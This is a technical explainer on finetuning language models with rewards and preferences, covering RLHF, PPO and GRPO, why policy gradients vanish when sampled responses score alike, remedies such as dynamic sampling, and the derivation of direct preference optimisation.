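# Direct preference optimisation and the vanishing gradients of reinforcement finetuning

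## How language models are finetuned with rewards and preferences

Finetuning trains a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict what comes next from a very large body of text, to answer questions, follow instructions or solve problems. It adjusts the model's parameters using a much smaller amount of more targeted data. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good responses. In reinforcement finetuning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO). Like much reinforcement finetuning, DPO learns from comparisons between responses, but it uses a supervised loss and doesn't sample from the model during training.

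### From tokens to a policy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt and whatever it has written so far, the network computes one real number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers, the logits, can take any value, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K} \exp(z_{k'})}$$

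Here $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between logits. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response.

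The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, and parameters $\theta$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$$

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the standard setting becomes simpler when the policy is a language model. The prompt is the situation, the entire response counts as a single action rather than a long chain of moves as in a board game, and one reward arrives at the end.

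The number of possible actions is enormous, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ different responses of 200 tokens. Even a relatively likely response, with an average probability of one half per token, has a total probability of around $10^{-60}$. Practitioners therefore work with log-probabilities, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum.

If people have already written good responses to a set of prompts, the obvious course is to make the model more likely to produce them. SFT does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the target responses:

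$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The targets in supervised finetuning (SFT) come from outside the model, so the method can use them even if the model would never have written them. A very unlikely target produces a large loss. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the SFT gradient for a prompt need not vanish unless the loss is close to its minimum.

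SFT requires good demonstrations, which are expensive, and some qualities, such as a lack of bias or toxicity, are hard to convey through a single correct answer. A model trained by imitation also learns the faults of the people who wrote the text. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant. It should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but its own code should resemble the best code in its training data, which may be rare.

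### Rewards from human comparisons

A reward function $r(x, y)$ assigns a number to a response. For some tasks, a program can compute this number. It can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, or use a metric such as ROUGE to score a summary by its overlap with a reference text. No such program exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the best-known early example, InstructGPT. People compared outputs from the models, and their preferences were used as the reward for finetuning GPT-3. When the reward comes from human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

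People usually find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a score. Each such judgement yields a preference pair: a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. To get from pairs to scores one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P_{12} = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

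Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $P_{12}$ is the chance that a judge prefers the first to the second. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time; a difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The formula is a softmax over two items, and again only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change any predicted preference, so the comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

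This is a fairly strong assumption about people. It places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, so it cannot represent judges who tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with its output layer replaced by a small one that returns a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

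$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

According to Lambert, this stage of InstructGPT's training used about 33,000 prompts. It came after SFT on roughly 10,000 examples and before reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts.

A reward model is only reliable for text that resembles what it was trained on. A policy that chases its score without restraint can wander into strange text that the reward model overrates, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The standard objective for RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is usually the SFT model:

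$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses from the policy. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty, so a large value keeps the policy close to the reference model and a small one gives it more room to increase reward. Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so the penalty has an effect only after the policy has changed. Lambert notes that many recipes for training models to reason, where a program checks the answers, now omit the penalty.

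### The policy gradient

To raise the expected reward, training needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space along which it rises fastest. Write $V(x;\theta)$ for the expected reward on prompt $x$, leaving the KL penalty aside. The derivation takes one line:

$$\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

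The second step uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$ and introduces a baseline $b(x)$, which can be any number that does not depend on the response. The baseline does not change the gradient. Since probabilities sum to one, the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ under the policy is zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves it at zero. If the baseline is the expected reward, responses that score above average become more likely and those that score below average become less likely, each in proportion to its distance from the average.

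One can estimate this expectation by sampling a few responses from the current policy, scoring them, and averaging the bracketed quantity over the sample. The average equals the true gradient in expectation, provided the baseline does not depend on the response it multiplies. Sampling is necessary because the expectation runs over about $10^{940}$ responses, too many to compute exactly. One also cannot differentiate through the choice of a token, because the chosen token does not vary smoothly with the parameters. Most algorithms for reinforcement finetuning refine this estimate.

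Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the usual choice in early RLHF. It samples a batch of responses and, because generating them takes a lot of compute, takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses, so PPO weights each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. On the first step of each batch this ratio is 1, and the update is the plain policy gradient. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band around 1. A separate network called the value model predicts the expected reward. This prediction is the baseline, and subtracting it from the reward gives the advantage.

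Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of four responses is correct, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. If all four are wrong, every numerator is zero, so the reward provides no signal on that prompt. The rest of GRPO, including the clipped ratio, closely follows PPO.

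### Why people looked for alternatives

Some of the difficulties are engineering problems. The model has to generate text during training, one token at a time. Lambert identifies this as a major bottleneck for reasoning models, whose answers can run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, because one slow answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. Training on somewhat outdated responses in the meantime recovers the lost time, but those samples no longer come from exactly the policy that the formula assumes. PPO with a learned reward also has to keep four copies of the language model in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, lists this among the reasons why PPO needs more computing resources than SFT or DPO.

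A gradient estimated from a handful of sampled responses is noisy, especially when rewards are sparse. Baselines help, but a value model is itself hard to train. Results also depend on seemingly minor implementation choices, such as how to average the loss. In an example of Lambert's, averaging within each response before averaging across responses gives every token of a four-token answer a gradient of 0.25 and every token of a seven-token answer 0.14. Two other common ways of averaging give all the tokens equal gradients.

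Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex and often unstable. They reported finding no prompt or sampling temperature at which one publicly available PPO-trained dialogue model beat the untuned model they compared it with. Because this result concerns a single model and comes from people proposing a replacement, it is better evidence of how easily PPO could go wrong in 2023 than of what PPO can achieve. With several more years of evidence, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning has kept winning out over simpler methods despite its cost.

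### A noisy estimate and a small gradient

The vanishing gradient is a slightly different problem from these, though it is easy to confuse with noise. A toy example separates the two. A policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and succeeds with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected reward is $p$ and its true gradient is $p(1-p)$.

Suppose first that the policy succeeds half the time and the true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, one sampled response gives an estimate of 0.5 after a success and 0 after a failure. These estimates average to the true gradient, but neither equals it. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes the estimate exactly 0.25 in both cases, which removes the noise without changing the true gradient.

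Suppose instead that the policy succeeds once in ten thousand attempts. The true gradient is then about 0.0001, some 2,500 times smaller than at a 50% success rate. More samples or a better baseline would estimate the gradient more precisely but would not make it larger. Even with the exact gradient at every step and a learning rate of 1, the policy would need around 10,000 steps to reach a 50% success rate, then 13 more to reach 90%.

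The two cases differ in reward standard deviation, the spread of rewards over the responses that the current policy would give to one prompt. It is 0.5 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. It would also be 0.01 for a policy that failed only once in ten thousand attempts, but the small gradient would do little harm there because the average reward could hardly increase.

A noisy gradient estimate and a small true gradient can look identical in a real training run, because a group of eight responses with identical rewards gives an estimate of zero in both cases. In the first case, this happens by chance to one group in 128, and a larger group would usually fix it. In the second, it happens to more than 99.9% of groups, and zero is very nearly the correct value. More samples or better baselines help with noise, but a small true gradient calls for a different starting policy, different training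 responses or a different objective.

Razin and colleagues proved that the second problem is general: for any prompt on which the reward standard deviation is small, the expected gradient nearly vanishes, even if the average reward is poor. They suggested changing the objective as one direction for further work, and listed DPO among the examples. DPO looks like a natural candidate because its loss contains no average over freshly sampled responses and no explicit reward, so their theorem does not apply to it directly. But the gradient of a supervised loss on preference pairs has factors of its own that may shrink. Do objectives without sampled policy gradients avoid vanishing gradients, or do their gradients vanish for other reasons?

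## Why the policy gradient vanishes when sampled responses score alike

Reinforcement finetuning weights each response by the policy's probability of producing it. A response that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect on the gradient, however good it is. Likely responses have more weight, but if they all receive about the same reward, making one more likely at the expense of another barely changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero.

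Both effects appear in the formula for a response of a single token. Let $\pi_k$ be the probability of token $k$, $z_k$ its logit, $r_k$ its reward and $V$ the expected reward. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k\,(r_k - V)$$

Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 0.0001, while all the others earn 0. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the good token's logit is about 0.0001, because the token's probability is tiny. For a bad token with a probability of one half, the derivative is −0.00005, because that token's reward is almost equal to the average. Under SFT with the good token as the target, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - \pi_k$, or 0.9999.

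### A bound on the gradient

Razin and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with responses of any length. For rewards between −1 and 1, they showed that

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\, L\, \gamma(x;\theta)\; \mathrm{std}(x;\theta)^{2/3}$$

Here $\mathrm{std}(x;\theta)$ is the reward standard deviation for the prompt and $L$ is the response length in tokens. The factor $\gamma$ bounds how much a small change in the parameters can change the logits. It is the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters, over all positions in the response and all possible preceding texts. The expected reward does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound is just as tight for a policy that nearly always fails as for one that nearly always succeeds.

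The proof separates responses whose reward lies within a distance $c$ of the average from those farther away. By Chebyshev's inequality, the distant responses have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{std}^2/c^2$. Rewards are bounded and no token's log-probability has a gradient larger than $2\gamma$, so the distant responses contribute at most $4L\gamma\,\mathrm{std}^2/c^2$. Among the nearby responses, no choice of token can shift the expected reward by more than $2c$, so they contribute at most $2L\gamma c$. A smaller $c$ reduces the contribution of the nearby responses but lets more responses count as distant. Setting $c = \mathrm{std}^{2/3}$ makes both bounds proportional to $\mathrm{std}^{2/3}$, for a total of at most $6L\gamma\,\mathrm{std}^{2/3}$.

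The true gradient is often much smaller than this bound. In the one-parameter example from the previous section, it equals the square of the standard deviation, which falls far faster than the two-thirds power. With hundreds of tokens and an unknown $\gamma$, the bound is also too loose to predict the size of the gradient in a real model. The theorem does establish that the gradient goes to zero as the rewards draw together, provided $\gamma$ does not grow to compensate.

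Earlier work had shown that policy gradients vanish when a softmax policy is nearly deterministic. Language models rarely are, because they can usually phrase an answer in many ways. The theorem shows that the gradients also vanish when a policy writes thousands of different responses that all earn equally low rewards.

### PPO and Adam

PPO maximises a clipped surrogate instead of the expected reward itself, so the theorem needs an extension. Razin and colleagues showed that the gradients of the two objectives differ by at most

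$$\frac{12\, L\, \gamma(x;\theta)}{\delta}\;\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where the clipping band runs from $1-\delta$ to $1+\delta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The total variation distance TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. It is zero on the first step of each batch and normally stays small, because PPO refreshes the old policy so often. A prompt with a small reward standard deviation therefore has a small gradient under PPO too. They proved a similar result for the less common version of PPO that uses a KL penalty in place of clipping.

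Adam, the usual choice of optimiser, can compensate for small gradients only if nearly every prompt in the batch has a similarly small one. It divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, so small gradients can still produce steps of ordinary size. But it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, not each prompt's gradient separately. If one prompt contributes a gradient of size 1 and another contributes 0.001, the first still contributes a thousand times as much after rescaling. When nearly all the gradients are small, Adam would also magnify the sampling noise.

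### Evidence from seven text-generation datasets

Razin and colleagues measured how common such prompts are in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They used two pretrained models, GPT-2 and T5-base, and estimated the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's reward from ten sampled responses. In three of the datasets (NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen), many prompts had a near-zero standard deviation and a poor average reward. The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of answering a question about it or describing a table, and these continuations all scored about equally badly.

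They then trained the models with PPO and, separately, with SFT on reference answers. The table gives the average rewards on the training prompts. Each dataset has its own reward function, so rewards can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Task | Pretrained | Reinforcement finetuning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | answer questions about a text | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.493 |
| ToTTo | describe a table in a sentence | 0.024 | 0.098 | 0.305 |
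| CommonGen | write a sentence from given concepts | 0.130 | 0.163 | 0.224 |
| IWSLT 2017 | translate | 0.175 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | summarise news | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.279 |
| DailyDialog | continue a conversation | 0.191 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| IMDB | continue a film review positively | 0.831 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

Reinforcement finetuning fell well short of SFT on the three datasets with many prompts whose reward standard deviation was low, but came close or did better on the other four. The pattern also held for individual prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the size of its later change in reward was 0.48 under reinforcement finetuning and 0.05 under SFT. On ToTTo the figures were 0.46 and 0.16. The relationship was much weaker on CommonGen, at 0.18 and 0.07.

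The comparison favours SFT for reasons unrelated to gradient size. On six of the seven datasets, the reward measures how closely a response matches a reference text, and SFT trains the model to imitate that text. The experiments also do not separate the effect of a small true gradient from that of poor exploration, where PPO's gradient estimates are noisy because the policy almost never samples a good response.

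### Experiments with exact gradients

Razin and colleagues separated them by using tasks with few possible outputs. They chose the MNIST images of handwritten digits, the CIFAR10 photographs and the STS-B sentence pairs, which have between six and ten labels each. With so few labels, one can compute the exact gradient from the reward of every output, without sampling.

Each network was first trained on several randomly chosen labels per example, so it learned to spread its probability evenly over them. In finetuning, each example had one correct label with a reward of 1, and every other label had a reward of −1. For 10% of the examples, the correct label was not among those the network had seen with that example in the first stage. The network gave these labels almost no probability, so nearly all of its outputs for these examples earned −1 and the reward standard deviation was close to zero.

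Reinforcement finetuning failed to reach a high reward on these examples in 5,000 passes through the data, but reached one easily on the other 90%. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent made the failure worse. When the wrong labels earned 0.5 instead of −1, the network started with a fairly high average reward, but the low-deviation examples still barely improved. Poor exploration cannot explain these results, because the gradients were exact.

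They also calculated how long training takes in a simplified case: a linear classifier with orthonormal inputs and a very small learning rate. Take an example that the initial model gets wrong, with equal probabilities on all the wrong labels. The time until the model classifies it correctly satisfies

$$t_{\mathrm{RL}} = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{std}^2}\right), \qquad t_{\mathrm{SFT}} = O\!\left(\log \frac{1}{\mathrm{std}}\right)$$

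where $\Omega$ marks a lower limit and $O$ an upper limit, up to constants, and std is the initial reward standard deviation. If it falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the lower limit for reinforcement finetuning grows about a hundredfold, while the upper limit for SFT roughly doubles. The reason is the same factor as in the single-token formula. Reinforcement finetuning pushes up the correct label's logit at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that label's probability, and SFT pushes it up at a rate proportional to $1-p$. Real networks share parameters between prompts, so progress on easy prompts may help with hard ones in a way that this model excludes.

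### Supervised finetuning as a remedy

Razin and colleagues tried three common adjustments to reinforcement finetuning on NarrativeQA, with three settings of each, and none matched the training reward of 0.101 that the default settings gave. A higher learning rate, which gives larger steps, reached 0.053 at best. A higher sampling temperature, which flattens the policy's distribution and so produces more varied responses, reached at most 0.077. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying varied, reached at most 0.080.

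A higher learning rate doesn't help because it multiplies every prompt's gradient by the same number, so the low-deviation prompts keep their negligible share. Raising the temperature or encouraging entropy can make the gradient larger, but with so many possible responses, the added variety is unlikely to move the model towards good answers. Natural policy gradient would in theory fix the poor optimisation landscape, but it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, which is infeasible for a language model.

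A round of SFT before reinforcement finetuning raised the NarrativeQA reward to 0.537. The same procedure raised the reward on ToTTo from 0.095 to 0.342 and on CommonGen from 0.164 to 0.265. Most of the improvement on NarrativeQA came from imitation, since SFT alone had reached 0.493. Results with less SFT give better evidence that it also makes the later reinforcement finetuning more effective. When SFT used only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement finetuning still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. The reward immediately after the brief SFT was noticeably lower than after full SFT, but reinforcement finetuning closed almost the whole gap. The brief SFT also considerably reduced the number of low-deviation prompts.

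A few demonstrations seem to be enough to show the model what kind of response the task calls for. Some of its samples then score better than others, and the policy gradient depends on these differences. This explanation also suggests that SFT helps only if it gives the model a reasonable chance of writing a good response, which is much easier to achieve for the format of an answer than for a difficult proof.

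*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) links excessive SFT to a policy that puts nearly all its probability on a narrow set of responses. At the worst point of training, in 85% of the groups that GRPO sampled, all responses had the same reward, so those groups gave no gradient.

The 2023 experiments used small models and did not use rewards learned from human preferences, so they did not show whether the problem would matter in the larger RLHF pipelines developers were already using.

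### Accurate reward models with low variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines learned rewards. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the policy gradient depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that scores a good answer at 0.501, a mediocre one at 0.500 and a bad one at 0.499 ranks every pair correctly but produces a very small gradient.

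They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the reward variance is the square of the standard deviation, measured under the initial policy and averaged over the training prompts. The 2023 theorem alone would not give this result, since a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives also vanish when the variance is low, which rules out a rapid recovery. The limit applies to progress on any reward, including the true quality that the reward model is supposed to measure.

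The experiments finetuned Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and used an existing high-quality reward model in place of human judgement. Five other reward models were trained on different mixtures of data. A sixth ranked every pair of responses exactly as the model standing in for human judgement did, but its scores were deliberately squeezed together. All the reward models were put on a common scale before they were compared, because multiplying all rewards by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold without separating the responses any better.

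The perfectly accurate reward model raised true reward significantly more slowly than the other five, even though their accuracy on the policy's own responses was only 59% to 66%. Its reward variance was 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the others. Across the reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Both correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

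In the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and sometimes fell, as the policy found responses that the reward model scored too highly. An experiment with four publicly available reward models showed that high variance alone is not enough either. The model with the highest variance gave the largest increase in its own score, but not a higher true reward, because it was inaccurate.

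Variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate the responses of one language model but give nearly equal scores to everything another writes. In these experiments, the best reward model changed with the policy, which a single leaderboard of reward models cannot reflect. The reward models had up to 8 billion parameters and the policies up to 3 billion, so the results extend the 2023 findings to learned rewards but not to models as large as those leading developers train.

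### Groups with equal rewards in GRPO

When a program checks the answers, rewards usually take only two values, and the problem takes a simpler form. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and GRPO samples $G$ independent responses, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With groups of 16 responses, about 19% of groups give no gradient when the success rate is 10%, and about 98% give none when it is 0.1%. More than half give none once the success rate falls below about 4%, or below about 8% with groups of 8.

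GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, but this offsets only a little of the shrinkage. Dividing by the exact standard deviation would partly offset it. In the earlier one-parameter example with a success rate of one in ten thousand, the true gradient is 0.0001 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the result would be 0.01, a hundred times the gradient. But only about one in 600 groups of 16 contains a success. In the other groups the rewards are identical, and implementations set the advantages to zero to avoid dividing by zero. Averaged over all groups, GRPO's update is about 0.0004, roughly four times the true gradient.

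*ExTra* (2026) proves that when all sampled responses to a prompt score the same, the reward part of GRPO's objective is zero for every value of the parameters, so taking several steps on the same batch does not help. If training includes a KL penalty, only the penalty contributes a gradient for that prompt, and it pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

This can easily go unnoticed because, according to *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), loss and accuracy curves can look stable even when the updates are no longer useful. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a more direct check, the share of prompts whose sampled responses differ in reward. It also helps to count all-correct groups separately from all-wrong ones, because a prompt that the policy always solves needs no further training.

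*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of prompts on which every response failed and the model's relative performance. Some of this correlation is expected whatever the cause, because a better model fails completely on fewer prompts.

### Dynamic sampling and other remedies

The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, which a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced in *DAPO* (2025). The algorithm samples 16 responses to each prompt, discards any prompt on which all or none are correct, and tries new prompts until the batch is full. The team trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Four other changes, added in turn, raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. That was the largest single gain,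 though its size may depend on the changes already in place. Despite the extra sampling, training did not take noticeably longer overall, because the model needed fewer steps.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) later reported less favourable results for dynamic sampling. With groups of 8, it improved the surrogate objective but not task accuracy, and it substantially increased the computation required. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove correct responses and leave only inferior ones to compare. But the rule in *DAPO* drops whole groups, never individual responses, so the implementation may have differed or the explanation may be wrong.

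Even when dynamic sampling works, it replaces a hard prompt with one that has mixed results, so the hard prompt still contributes no gradient. The team introduced it because more prompts become fully solved as training proceeds, leaving fewer useful ones in each batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every prompt gets the same group size, the hardest ones are nearly always discarded and training concentrates on problems of medium difficulty.

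*Reinforce-Ada* instead proposes adapting the number of samples to the prompt. This helps when correct responses are rare but not extremely rare. Finding one takes 100 samples on average at a success rate of 1%, which may be practical, but 10,000 at a rate of 0.01%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of a correct response on prompts where such responses are scarce, so that the policy learns more from each one. This adds fewer than 30 lines of code to DAPO, but like adaptive sampling, it can help only after the policy has produced a correct response.

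Other methods avoid wasting computation on these prompts or find another way to learn from them. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including GRESO and RL-ZVP. GRESO uses earlier training to predict which prompts will be uninformative and skips them before generating any responses. RL-ZVP calculates non-zero advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. According to *COPO* (2025), discarding such prompts is a mistake because their responses still contain information about how the policy should change overall.

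*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) describes a reward that mixes correctness with diversity:

$$R = \delta R_{\mathrm{acc}} + (1-\delta) R_{\mathrm{div}}$$

If every response in a group is equally correct or equally wrong, the variance of the mixed reward is $(1-\delta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}[R_{\mathrm{div}}]$, which is positive whenever some responses are more distinctive than others. The gradient no longer vanishes, but on that prompt it favours variety regardless of correctness. The entropy bonus on NarrativeQA had the same weakness. Variety may help more on a problem where several quite different approaches are plausible, since a policy that tries more of them is more likely to find one that works.

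### Changing the objective

All these remedies keep the policy gradient and change the starting policy, the reward, the sampling or the weights. In the 2023 proof, the gradient vanishes because the softmax is combined with an average over the policy's own responses, so a more basic option would be to replace one of the two. Razin and colleagues mention earlier proposals to replace the softmax with a different function, but did not try them on language models. They also note that value-based methods, which learn to predict the reward of each action instead of following a policy gradient, do not have this problem.

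When they suggested modifying the objective, they cited DPO and four other recent works: Lu and colleagues' *Quark* (2022), Hu and colleagues' *Aligning Language Models with Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Dong and colleagues' *RAFT* (2023), and Gulcehre and colleagues' *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023). They did not analyse the gradients of any of the five or include them in their experiments.

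## How direct preference optimisation is derived and what its gradient contains

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF but does not follow that objective's gradient. Rafailov and colleagues solved for the best policy analytically and rearranged the solution into a supervised loss on preference pairs. The gradient of this loss is a product of a few factors, and we can check whether and when each one shrinks.

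### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the policy $\pi$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation. The reward can then move inside the logarithm, since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

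This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. Its values do not sum to one, but dividing them by their sum gives a distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which is only approximately true of a real network.

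The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose one response has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1, while all the others have a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the best policy gives that response a probability of 96%. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability is only 0.7%. The best policy for $\beta = 0.1$ is therefore far from the reference model, where training usually starts, but the policy gradient there is only about 0.001.

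Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The second step is to take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The partition function is still there, but it now appears as a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so when the third step substitutes this expression into it, the partition function cancels:

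$$P_{12} = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_1 - \beta \log \rho_2\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

Comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward, and here that limitation is what makes the method practical.

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Define the implicit reward of a response as $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and the margin of a preference pair as $m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The DPO loss is then

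$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(m_\theta)\big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward network's output. For each pair, training needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model. Lambert goes through the same four steps line by line in *Lecture 6* and points out that, because the reference model is frozen, its log-probabilities can be computed in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half.

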